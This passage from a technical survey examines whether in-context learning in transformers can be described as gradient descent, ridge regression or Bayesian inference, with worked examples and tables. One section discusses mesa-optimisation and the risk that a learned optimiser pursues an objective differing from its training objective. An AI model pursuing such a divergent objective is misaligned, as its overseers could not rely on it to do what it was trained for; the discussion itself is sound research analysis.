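Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. They combined one-directional tasks, such as converting lower case to upper case, with their reverses. Each table cell gives the accuracy of ordinary prompting, then that of the task vector, in percent.

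| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

The first row is the clearest, because ordinary prompting is still perfect on the mixed task, while in the other rows the mixed task is harder for ordinary prompting too. The theory predicts both exceptions. The task vector reached 98% when the task was to copy a letter, so that x equals y. With antonyms, which may behave like opposite vectors, it reached 73%, against 83% for ordinary prompting.

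These results fit the proposal but do not prove it for language models, because a vector that stored only one of the two directions would also be right about half the time. The vector also often works better than one real example. On Llama-13B, it raised accuracy without any examples in the prompt to 74% on translation and 85% on linguistic tasks, compared with 58% and 56% for one ordinary example. A combination of ten examples can be more informative than a single one, so "one example" describes the vector's form rather than how much it helps.

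Dong and colleagues' theory places the task vector at the arrow, but Yang and colleagues found none there in models trained from scratch. This may be partly because the vector would not have helped those models. Dong and colleagues report that arrow tokens did not improve their linear transformers' predictions. They argue that the extra copies of the task become useful when training randomly drops tokens, and that other disturbances in language model training may have a similar effect.

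### From a fixed vector to a task operator

If one vector at one position is too little, a natural remedy is to record what the examples do throughout the network. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity for softmax attention. Let u′ be the output that a head would give if it could not see the examples, and let u be its output when it can. Then

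u = wu′ + b,

where w is the share of attention that remains on tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head collects from the examples. Dividing b by 1 − w gives m, the weighted average of the values in the examples, so the identity becomes

u = u′ + (1 − w)(m − u′).

If the examples receive 80% of the attention, the output moves 80% of the way from u′ to m. This has the same form as the averaging update above, with 1 − w as the rate. Each head recomputes this rate for every token.

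To make a task operator, Xiong and colleagues record w and b for every head and layer, average them over a set of prompts, and apply the averages in a run without examples. The averages are fixed, but their effect depends on the new input because w multiplies the head's current output. The next table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen3-8B. The vectors and the operator come from eight examples, and the ordinary prompt also contains eight.

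| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 49 | 37 | 67 | 69 |
| Uppercase | 0 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse | 0 | 9 | 21 | 60 | 67 |
| Deduplicate | 0 | 9 | 57 | 66 | 77 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 59 | 74 | 64 | 79 | 91 |

The fixed vectors do well on Uppercase but mostly fail on Reverse and Deduplicate, where the output depends on the details of the whole input sequence. On Llama3.1-8B, neither vector exceeded 7% on either task, while the operator reached 52% and 28%.

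Two further experiments on Qwen3-4B show where the advantage comes from. When Xiong and colleagues applied the operator only to the fixed tokens of the prompt template, where earlier methods also intervene, its accuracy on Reverse fell from 39% to 8%. Much of the examples' effect on this task therefore occurs at the query and answer tokens. When they used only w or only b at the template tokens, accuracy on all the word and letter tasks fell to zero, even after they refitted the remaining part. The examples replace part of each head's normal output as well as adding to it, and a vector that is only added cannot reproduce this.

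### The vector and the procedure behind it

The network stores the result of learning from the examples in a task vector. As with any least-squares estimate, many procedures could have produced that result, and the later layers would apply it to the query in the same way regardless. A successful insertion therefore does not show whether a learning rate was used to compute θ.

The task vector may also form before the solver runs. In Dong and colleagues' linear transformers, the first layer forms the combined examples, and the remaining layers run GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. The task vector is then part of the data for gradient descent, and each of the later layers has a learning rate.

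Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, judge a task vector by the KL divergence between the predictions it produces and those of ordinary prompting. Across four extraction methods, a smaller divergence generally went with higher accuracy. To reduce the divergence, they use ridge regression to learn a linear map from the hidden state without examples to the change that the examples cause. Their vectors improved average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier methods on eight classification benchmarks. The researchers compute the closed-form ridge solution themselves, so its success is not evidence that the language model solves a ridge problem.

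Task vectors count against the 2022 construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which each layer updates the output slot of every example and query token, but no token holds the weights of the small model. The hidden state at the query token would hold an answer for the plum, so inserting it into a run about corn would not help. When insertion works, the network must have stored something it can apply to other queries. In a small regression model, one could calculate the weights implied by an inserted vector, as Akyürek and colleagues did for ordinary prompts, and check whether they match those from a single gradient step or from least squares.

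## When a learning rate can be read off a model

The clearest case is a single linear attention layer, because proofs from 2023 show which weights minimise its training loss on random regression tasks. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that with these weights, the layer takes one gradient step from zero, with a preconditioner if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* independently proved a very similar result and allowed for noise in the outputs. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that training by gradient flow reaches this solution from a suitable random start.

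### The best size for a single step

In the simplest case one can derive the learning rate by hand. Suppose that a prompt has n examples in d dimensions, that the inputs, the query and the true weights w all have independent standard Gaussian entries, and that the outputs contain no noise. With the loss averaged over n, one step from zero gives the estimate

ŵ = (η/n) Xᵀy = (η/n) Sw.

The expected squared prediction error is again the expected squared distance between the weights. Averaging over w gives

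E‖ŵ − w‖² = d − (2η/n) E[tr S] + (η²/n²) E[tr S²],

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of S is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which averages nd. The trace of S² is the sum of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all i and j. The n terms that pair an input with itself average d(d + 2) each, and the other n(n − 1) terms average d each, so the total is nd(n + d + 1). Dividing the error by d leaves

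1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n,

which is smallest at

η = n/(n + d + 1) = 1/(1 + (d + 1)/n).

Ahn and colleagues obtain the same value in proving that no other weights do better. For the 20 dimensions and 40 examples used by Garg and colleagues, η is 40/61 (about 0.66) if the loss is averaged over the examples and 1/61 (about 0.016) if it is summed. The next table gives the best η for an averaged loss at d = 20, along with the expected error divided by d.

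| Examples | Best η | Error after one step | Error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The best η is below 1 because S/n differs from the identity matrix in any finite prompt, so a full step overshoots in the directions where the inputs happen to be large.

This η depends on the length of the training prompts and stays fixed when the trained layer is given longer ones. A layer that averages over the examples, trained on prompts of 40, will recover only 66% of each true weight from a very long prompt, so its error levels off at about 0.12. If the layer sums over the examples instead, its estimate from 400 examples will be more than six times too large. Both failures follow from the value of η, so they can be checked.

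### Noise and unequal inputs

With output noise of variance σ², the general formula in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* reduces, for a summed loss, to

η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

Noise therefore lowers the learning rate η, but only slightly unless the noise is large. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, raising σ² from 0 to 1 lowers η by less than 2%, while the best ridge penalty rises from 0 to 1.

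The proof also explains why the layer learns a gradient step instead of ridge regression. Apart from a constant, the training loss is the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge solution with λ = σ². A linear attention layer cannot reach that solution, because its implied weights are at most a quadratic function of the example inputs and the ridge solution contains a matrix inverse. Training therefore finds the gradient step that is closest to ridge regression on average. The paper proves that the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression even when a random neural network generates the outputs. The gradient step is therefore largely a consequence of the layer's architecture and does not show that gradient descent suits the task.

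When the inputs have unequal variances, no single learning rate is enough, as with Zheng and colleagues' sequences, whose entries differ in size. Let sᵢ be the variance of the inputs in the i-th principal direction. For an averaged loss without noise, Ahn and colleagues' optimal step in that direction is

aᵢ = 1/[(1 + 1/n)sᵢ + (1/n)Σsₖ].

With variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are 0.16 and 0.40 for four examples, and 0.24 and 0.87 for 40. For very long prompts, they approach the inverses of the variances, 1/4 and 1.

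This preconditioner resembles the matrix (S + λI)⁻¹ in ridge regression. If the loss is a sum, the step in each direction becomes 1/[(n + 1)sᵢ + Σsₖ], where (n + 1)sᵢ is close to the average eigenvalue of S and the total variance Σsₖ replaces λ. But the layer uses the average data matrix of its training prompts, whereas ridge regression uses that of the current prompt. If every prompt had the same S, the two could agree exactly.

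Zhang and colleagues found that their trained layer tolerated several kinds of shift between training and test prompts, but not a change in the input distribution. It remained brittle even when the training prompts had varied input distributions. Larger nonlinear transformers were more robust, especially after varied training, so a fixed preconditioner describes them less well.

The proofs also become weaker with depth. If the weights let each layer update only its prediction, L layers perform L preconditioned steps. For two layers and standard Gaussian inputs, Ahn and colleagues proved that a pair of diagonal preconditioners minimises the loss among symmetric ones. For deeper networks, they could only identify points where the gradient of the training loss becomes arbitrarily small, including one that corresponds to GD++. Their three-layer experiments agreed with these solutions and reached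 a loss near zero. The step sizes in such a network adapt to the training distribution, whereas Adagrad, an optimiser that also has a separate step size for each coordinate, adapts them to the individual problem.

### Normalised gradient descent

Softmax attention can also take exact gradient steps, as Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, showed for classification. Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and the layer looks for a weight vector θ whose dot product with xᵢ has the same sign as yᵢ. Writing zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, the loss is

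L(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(−θ·zᵢ).

The negative gradient of this loss is (1/n) Σ exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ. Dividing it by L(θ) cancels the factor 1/n and leaves

Σ pᵢzᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ).

The pᵢ are softmax weights, so an attention layer with −θ as its query and the vectors zᵢ as both keys and values computes the normalised gradient exactly. The update is θ ← θ + ηΣpᵢzᵢ, where η is a constant in the value matrix. An example on the decision boundary, where θ·zᵢ = 0, receives three times as much weight as one with θ·zᵢ = ln 3, which θ already classifies correctly.

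The learning rate is easy to find here, but its value depends on the choice of loss. As gradient descent on L, the update has a rate of η/L(θ), which is η at θ = 0, where the loss is 1, and 10η once the loss has fallen to 0.1. Since ∇L/L is the gradient of log L, the update is also gradient descent on log L with a constant rate η. All these descriptions give the same θ at every layer.

Zhang and Cao also proved that training can find this solution. They trained one layer to reproduce a single step of ordinary gradient descent with rate α, starting from a random unit vector. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with variance σ² in each direction and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d². The layer learned normalised gradient descent instead, with a rate close to α·exp(σ²/2). The normalised step has to be multiplied by the loss at the starting vector to match the ordinary step,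 and exp(σ²/2) is roughly the average of that loss. At σ = 1, the layer's rate is about 1.65α. The algorithm and rate that produced the training targets are therefore not enough to determine those of the trained model.

### A learning rate that depends on the query

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, describe softmax attention as a gradient step in another way. In their task, inputs lie on the unit sphere and belong to one of several classes, and the model outputs a probability for each class. One gradient step from zero on the classification loss gives the query q the scores

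(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·q),

where yᵢ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Kernel gradient descent replaces the dot product xᵢ·q with a similarity k(xᵢ, q), which is the dot product of transformed versions of the two inputs. For the similarity that they use, k is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart.

Softmax attention differs from this step in one respect, which is that it divides by the total similarity. Its scores are

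c Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, q)/Σk(xᵢ, q),

where c is a trained constant. To write this as a kernel gradient step, one has to set η to c divided by the average similarity between the query and the examples. The rate is 2c for a query with an average similarity of 0.5 and 10c for a query with an average similarity of 0.1, even if the examples are the same. Dragutinović and colleagues call it a context-adaptive learning rate.

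They trained one-layer models and compared them with the corresponding gradient steps, for example by checking whether the loss and the probability of the correct class agreed on 512 separate prompts. They concluded that trained linear and softmax layers both use the constructed solutions. Softmax attention did better on difficult versions of the task, which they attributed to both the shape of the kernel and the adaptive rate, based on ablations.

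The formula is useful, but "learning rate" is an unusual name for this quantity. In ordinary training, the learning rate affects the fitted function before any query arrives. Here each query has its own rate, so the predictions don't all come from one function trained at one rate. The same scores can also be read as c times a weighted average of the labels. This reading involves no update step, and c only sets how confident the model is. The match with trained models supports the formula but not one reading over the other, because the two are algebraically identical.

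### What fixes the scale

A learning rate always appears in a product with other quantities. Ahn and colleagues' solution is unique only "up to re-scaling", and von Oswald and colleagues had to remove the same freedom in 2022 before they could compare weights. A preconditioner adds to the ambiguity, since a rate η with preconditioner A gives the same step as a rate 2η with preconditioner A/2. In Zhang and Cao's layer, the ambiguity is between η and the size of the features. If the scores use features β times as large, the layer performs normalised gradient descent on inputs scaled by β, and its rate is the value matrix's constant divided by β.

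Doubling the inputs and the query in the running regression example, while keeping the outputs the same, changes S from diag(4, 1) to diag(16, 4). Gradient descent with η = 0.1 then gives the same predictions as it did with η = 0.4 before the change. Multiplying η by the eigenvalues of S gives 1.6 and 0.4 in both cases. These products determine how much of the error each step removes, and they do not change with the units. So "the network's learning rate is 0.4" has a definite meaning only if the loss, the preconditioner and the scale of the inputs are also specified. DeltaNet's keys have unit length, which fixes that scale for β.

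A learning rate is hard to read off a deep network in practice because the inputs to a supposed gradient step are hidden features whose size can change from layer to layer. Two researchers who normalise these features differently can correctly report different learning rates for the same network.

### Solvers that have already converged

Even with the scale fixed, η cannot be recovered if the output no longer depends on it. In the running example, raising η from 0.25 to 0.26 changes the prediction for the query (1, 1) by 0.07 after one step, by 0.02 after ten steps and by about 0.00001 after 40. If a network took 40 steps, an observer could not recover the learning rate it used from predictions accurate to three decimals, because any stable rate that is not too small would fit equally well. The effect of the Newton-Schulz iteration's starting scale on the output shrinks even faster.

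A fitted learning rate should be reported with the range of values that fit about equally well. If the error of the fit hardly changes between η = 0.2 and η = 0.4, the fit is evidence for a convergent method but not for a particular rate. Even a narrow range doesn't guarantee that the model uses a learning rate, since four gradient steps fitted Hagiwara's apparent closed-form solver well only near η = 0.5. Intermediate layers are more informative than the final output if the solver is still far from convergence in those layers.

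### Agreement at one prompt length

Even when the output depends on η, another algorithm may produce the same output. Consider prompts with ten examples in one dimension, all with input x = 1. One gradient step from zero on the summed loss gives w = ηΣy, and ridge regression gives w = Σy/(10 + λ). With η = 1/11 and λ = 1, both estimates are Σy/11 whatever the labels are, so more prompts with these ten inputs cannot distinguish the two methods.

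With 20 examples, the gradient step still gives Σy/11, but ridge regression gives Σy/21. If the layer averages over the prompt, as softmax attention does, the learning rate that matches ridge regression at ten examples is 10/11. At 20 examples, this rate gives Σy/22, which is harder to distinguish from the ridge result. The table shows the prediction for x = 1 as a multiple of the average label.

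| Examples | One step, summed loss, η = 1/11 | One step, averaged loss, η = 10/11 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Longer prompts quickly rule out the summed step, but the averaged step differs most from ridge regression on very short prompts. An experimenter who only doubles the prompt length could miss a 5% difference and wrongly report a learning rate for a ridge solver. When the penalty is very strong, varying the number of examples does not help tell the methods apart, because ridge regression is then nearly the same as one gradient step with η = 1/λ.

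### A learning rate for any prompt

A more general result seems to find a learning rate in every transformer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a block in which an attention layer feeds a feed-forward network. Let a be the attention output at the query token without the context, let a′ be the output with the context, and let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. With the context present, the network receives Wa′. Dherin and colleagues look for a change ΔW that would produce the same result without the context, so that

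(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

The smallest such change, measured by the Frobenius norm, is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a gives the missing part, W(a′ − a), because aᵀa/‖a‖² = 1. For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and a′ = (2, 1). Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, ½, in its lower left corner, and adding it to W changes the output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The theorem holds for any context and any weights, including random weights before training, as long as a is not zero. The context part of the block can be a recurrent network instead of attention.

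If the context grows one token at a time, the corresponding changes ΔW form a sequence. Dherin and colleagues write each move from one ΔW to the next as a gradient step with learning rate h = 1/‖a‖². The loss for each step is linear in W, and they choose its slope so that the gradient step equals the move.

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can rewrite any sequence of additions as gradient steps. For example, depositing 50 in a bank account with balance b is a gradient step on the loss −50b with learning rate 1, or on the loss −5b with learning rate 10. They therefore treat the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output, as the substance of their result.

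The rate h predicts very little. It depends on the query without the context, so the number of examples, their inputs and the noise in their labels do not affect it. A linear loss has no curvature, so h has no stability limit. The rate also cancels from the output, because the theorem defines ΔW to reproduce Wa′. Even an untrained network has an h, so h can't be used to tell whether a model learns in context.

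In their treatment of linear attention, Dherin and colleagues choose weights that make the layer perform one least-squares gradient step with rate η, which they place in the key matrix. The formulas then contain both h and η. In the running example, h is ½ for the query (1, 1) and 1 for the query (1, 0), while η can be 0.4 for both. The prediction for (1, 1) is 7η, which doesn't depend on h, so only η behaves as a learning rate for the regression problem.

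The paper's experiments provide more evidence than the identity alone. They compared the implied weight changes in a transformer trained on linear regression with ordinary fine-tuning of its feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both reduced the test loss in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the implied changes are relevant to the task. But the measure of direction ignores size, so it is not evidence for any particular learning rate. In a separate check, a ten-layer network gave the same outputs, to about one part in a million, with either the context or the changed weights. This confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about learning.

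ΔW also differs from the result of training because it changes with each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. Dherin and colleagues therefore used least squares to fit one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries. As the number of queries grew, the fixed change also worked for new ones, at least in a one-layer model trained on regression. Such a change is much closer to what one would normally call learned weights, though the experimenters computed it, not the network.

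*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every token position, to later blocks and to the usual arrangement of layer normalisation. Each position in each block has its own implied change, ΔW, so the paper's test network, which had five blocks and read sequences of 51 tokens, had 255 changes for a single prompt. The changes for the last token showed no consistent relation from one block to the next. For earlier positions, the identity makes the query token produce the output of a different token, so ΔW also has to account for the difference between the two tokens. Because the theorem applies so generally, finding such a ΔW is not evidence of a particular learning algorithm.

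### Requirements for a meaningful attribution

These failures suggest what a learning-rate attribution has to include if it is to be more than a way of writing the output:

- It names the loss, the starting point and any preconditioner, and it fixes the scale of the inputs, so that the number has one value.
- Predictions, or readouts from intermediate layers, change noticeably when the number changes.
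- The number comes from one set of prompts and correctly predicts the model's behaviour on different ones, where rival methods would behave differently.
- Changing the number inside the network changes the output as the algorithm requires.

The single linear layer provably meets the first two requirements, and von Oswald and colleagues' 2022 experiments with enlarged inputs support the third. Dherin and colleagues' h has a definite formula but fails the second requirement.

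The table below lists ways to test the third requirement. The predictions assume that η and λ stay fixed after training. The last column gives published experiments or analyses that vary the same property.

| Change to the prompt | One gradient step | Ridge regression | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples | Grows with n if summed, keeps a constant bias if averaged | Approaches the true weights | Akyürek and colleagues; Akram and Vikalo |
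| Inputs doubled, true weights unchanged | Estimated weights become four times as large | Estimated weights move closer to the true ones | von Oswald and colleagues (2022) |
| Different spectrum of S | Too large a step in some directions, too small in others | Adjusts to the new S | Zhang and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| More label noise | Still applies the old η | Still applies the old λ | Akyürek and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |

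The test in the last row distinguishes a fixed constant from one that the network computes from the prompt. Retraining the model at each noise level makes this a different test, because the best η and the best λ then both change. But their predicted values differ greatly, and Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-fitting penalty followed the ridge formula.

### The influence of each label

Another test is to change one label slightly, run the model again and measure how much its prediction changes. The expected results below come from the formulas, not from a published experiment. The alignment measures of Dragutinović and colleagues vary the query rather than the labels, so they do not test how a model combines the labels.

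If the prompt again has ten examples at x = 1, online gradient descent at η = 0.4 replaces w with 0.6w + 0.4y after each one. The last label has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24, and the first 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.004. An order effect this large would be easy to see. Ridge regression at λ = 1 gives every label a weight of 1/11, or about 0.091. Equal weights would rule out online gradient descent with a constant rate, but not a gradient step on the whole prompt or recursive least squares, whose shrinking gains produce exactly the same weights as ridge regression.

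Unequal inputs can distinguish these methods. The influence of label i on the prediction for a query q is η(xᵢ·q) for one gradient step and xᵢᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹q for ridge regression. The next table gives these influences for the running example with query (1, 1).

| Method | Influence of the first label | Influence of the second label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
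| One gradient step, η = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Three gradient steps, η = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Least squares | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For a single gradient step, the ratio is 2 at every learning rate, so one can reject that method without fitting η, which avoids the problem of scale. Three gradient steps and ridge regression are close to each other, so separating them would require more queries or more varied inputs.

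In all these methods, a label's influence does not depend on the labels themselves. A model that selects among known tasks behaves differently. In the earlier example, both possible tasks predicted the same output for the first input, so changing the first label would not affect the choice between them, and that label's influence would be zero. If influence depended strongly on the labels, that would be evidence against every method in the table.

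### Changing the supposed rate

The most direct test is to find the weight or activation that supposedly holds η, multiply it by a constant and measure how the model's prediction changes. The expected results below are again calculated from the formulas. In a one-step linear layer the test reveals little, because doubling η doubles the prediction, as doubling any output weight would. The test becomes informative when the network repeats the step.

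After ten steps at η = 0.25, the prediction in the running example is 3.83. Halving η lowers it to 3.21, while raising η to 0.6 makes the iteration diverge and gives −24.93. If a number in the network is the learning rate, its effect should reverse abruptly near the stability limit of 0.5, and that limit should fall to a quarter when the inputs double. An ordinary output weight would produce neither effect. A ridge penalty would not produce the divergence either. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the prediction from 2.30 to 2.89, and no positive λ takes it above 4.

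This test can succeed even when the solver has converged. Small changes to η then leave the output almost unchanged, but moving η past the limit still makes the predictions diverge. The test requires a candidate that one can change independently. In a looped linear layer, the rescaled diagonal that von Oswald and colleagues identified in 2022 meets this requirement. Dherin and colleagues' h doesn't, because changing it means changing the attention output a, which also changes what the block computes.

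## What this means for calling in-context learning optimisation

A network can fail every test for a learning rate and still give the least-squares answer. Whether such a network optimises depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use for three different claims:

- The output minimises a loss.
- The network starts with a candidate answer and improves it step by step.
- Each step follows the gradient of the loss.

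A closed-form solver satisfies only the first claim. Newton-like iteration satisfies the first two, and gradient descent satisfies all three if it runs to convergence. But the third claim can hold without the first. In the running example, a single gradient step at η = 0.4 predicts 2.8, while the minimum of the loss gives 4. The one-layer linear network, the clearest case of a learning rate in a transformer, therefore does not minimise the loss on its prompt.

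| Method | Minimises the loss | Improves a candidate | Follows the gradient | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form least squares | Yes | No | No | None |
| Newton-Schulz iteration | At convergence | Yes, an estimate of the inverse of S | No | Only a starting scale |
| Conjugate gradient | At convergence | Yes | Yes, with corrected directions | Computed from the examples |
| Gradient descent, many steps | At convergence | Yes | Yes | η |
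| One gradient step | No | Once | Yes | η |

Without some restriction, the first and third claims are nearly empty, because any output minimises some loss. For example, a model that always predicts 7 minimises (p − 7)², where p is its prediction. The first claim is informative only if one names the loss before looking at the output.

The third claim has a similar problem. A single gradient step with S⁻¹ as the preconditioner gives the exact least-squares solution, so every exact solver counts as following the gradient if any preconditioner is allowed. Excluding exact solvers takes a further requirement, such as using the same preconditioner for every prompt.

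### Whether an exact solver searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ordinary training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible network weights. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser.

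This definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The optimiser is the person who designed the cap. A network that minimises a loss is therefore not necessarily an optimiser.

An exact least-squares solver arguably meets half of the definition, because it represents its objective explicitly. The squared loss equals ½wᵀSw − wᵀXᵀy up to a constant, so a network that holds S and Xᵀy has enough information to score any weight vector. But in the running example, the solver divides 4 by 4 and 3 by 1 without considering any other weights. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes it, although no optimiser could find weights with a lower loss.

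*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of part of the 2019 paper, argues that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a mesa-optimiser for it. Linear regression similarly has a simple rule, and a network that can carry out the division does not need to search.

Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, but it is unclear whether gradient descent searches, because it doesn't compare candidates with one another. It calculates a direction from the current candidate and moves that way. If that counts as search, the Newton-Schulz iteration also searches, for the inverse of S. Its objective would be to make the residual I − SM small, which does not involve the outputs y.

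Optimisation has no settled definition. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called it notoriously difficult to define. The forum version acknowledges that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimiser. The 2019 paper also leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives it is concerned about.

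They worry that a mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the training objective, and that the difference may appear only in unfamiliar situations. A harmless version of this can occur without any search. When von Oswald and colleagues gave regression prompts to a transformer trained on sequences, its errors resembled those of least squares fitted to false pairs as well as true ones. A closed-form solver would make the same mistake. To predict this failure, one has to know which loss the network fits, and whether it searches or uses a formula matters less.

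Despite its name, the mesa-layer is not a mesa-optimiser in the original sense, because its designers build in the solver and training determines only the problem it solves.

### Learned optimisation and known algorithms

Von Oswald and colleagues make the most direct case for learned optimisation. Their best argument is that a network running a gradient-based algorithm should show token binding and gradual preconditioning internally, which a theory of the outputs alone would not predict. They found signs of both.

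The term "gradient-based" is the weak point, because once the preconditioning is exact, the final gradient step of the construction returns the closed-form solution. Evidence for this construction therefore supports the claim that the network fits a least-squares model much more strongly than the claim that it does so by gradient descent.

Akyürek and colleagues more cautiously compare a network's behaviour with that of known algorithms. This can rule out a candidate, such as a single gradient step, but it cannot distinguish between methods that reach the same solution. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show that a network is one, though it can support the first of the three claims.

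### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayesian accounts start from the training data instead of an algorithm. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden concept. In a short biography, for example, the concept makes a name lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt that lists names and nationalities. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

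p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt).

The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(nr), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r approaches a negative number as n grows, the wrong concept's relative weight approaches zero. With r = −0.5 and equal prior probabilities, it is less than 1% after ten examples.

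Prompts do not look like training documents. "Mahatma Gandhi" might follow "German" in a list of examples, but it rarely does in ordinary text. This mismatch can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still reaches the best possible prediction if each example carries more information about the concept than the mismatch can cancel. If an example contributes 0.8 to the log-likelihood ratio and the mismatch cancels at most 0.3, then r is at most −0.5. If the concepts are too similar to meet this condition, longer examples still reduce the error.

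To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial language with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context on it, and their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. Experiments that removed the concept structure from the training data showed that in-context learning depended on it. The LSTM result shows that in-context learning on such data does not require attention, which the gradient-descent constructions depend on.

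The theory assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly. It therefore derives what the prediction should be, but not how the network computes it. It also cannot explain why larger models in these experiments learned better in context even when their training loss was the same.

This account implies optimisation only in the first sense, and for a different loss. With a Gaussian prior, the two descriptions coincide because the posterior mean is the ridge solution. They differ when the prior includes only a few tasks. In the earlier example with two tasks, the best average prediction after two examples was 3.76, while the weights that fit both examples exactly predict 4. The average minimises the expected error over the possible tasks, not the squared error on the prompt.

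### From generalising to memorising

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask which prior a trained transformer's behaviour matches. They trained transformers on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a wider distribution and compared them with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole distribution. For linear regression with Gaussian weights, the generalising predictor is ridge regression.

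Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then moved towards memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, classification and a task that involved estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

They describe a transformer's prediction as pM + (1 − p)G, where M and G are the two predictors' outputs. The weight p follows from a competition between accuracy and simplicity:

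log(p/(1 − p)) = cN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants c and α are fitted, along with a third constant inside ΔK. (Wurgaft and colleagues write the left-hand side as η, but it is a log-odds, not a learning rate.) Early in training ΔK dominates, so the network generalises until the first term overtakes it. If α = 0.5, doubling ΔK quadruples the training needed to reach this crossover.

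These three constants, fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, were enough to predict the transformers' outputs closely. In linear regression, the average R² was 0.97 across variations in network width, context length and task dimension. This is impressive for so few constants, but the results cover only sequences from the training tasks, in settings where two predictors explain most of the behaviour.

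The weight p describes a stage of training and has no counterpart in the algorithms discussed earlier. Suppose the memorising predictor returns 4 for the running example and ridge regression returns 2.3. A network with p = 0.3 then predicts 2.81, and one gradient step at η = 0.4 gives 2.80. An observer could therefore easily report a learning rate for a network that is partway between two Bayesian predictors.

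Researchers disagree about whether the generalising predictor is Bayesian, because it is not optimal for the finite set of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this depends on the assumptions. The predictor is optimal for the wider distribution, and learning it can also be optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions. Like Akyürek and colleagues' comparisons, their results describe what the network computes, not how.

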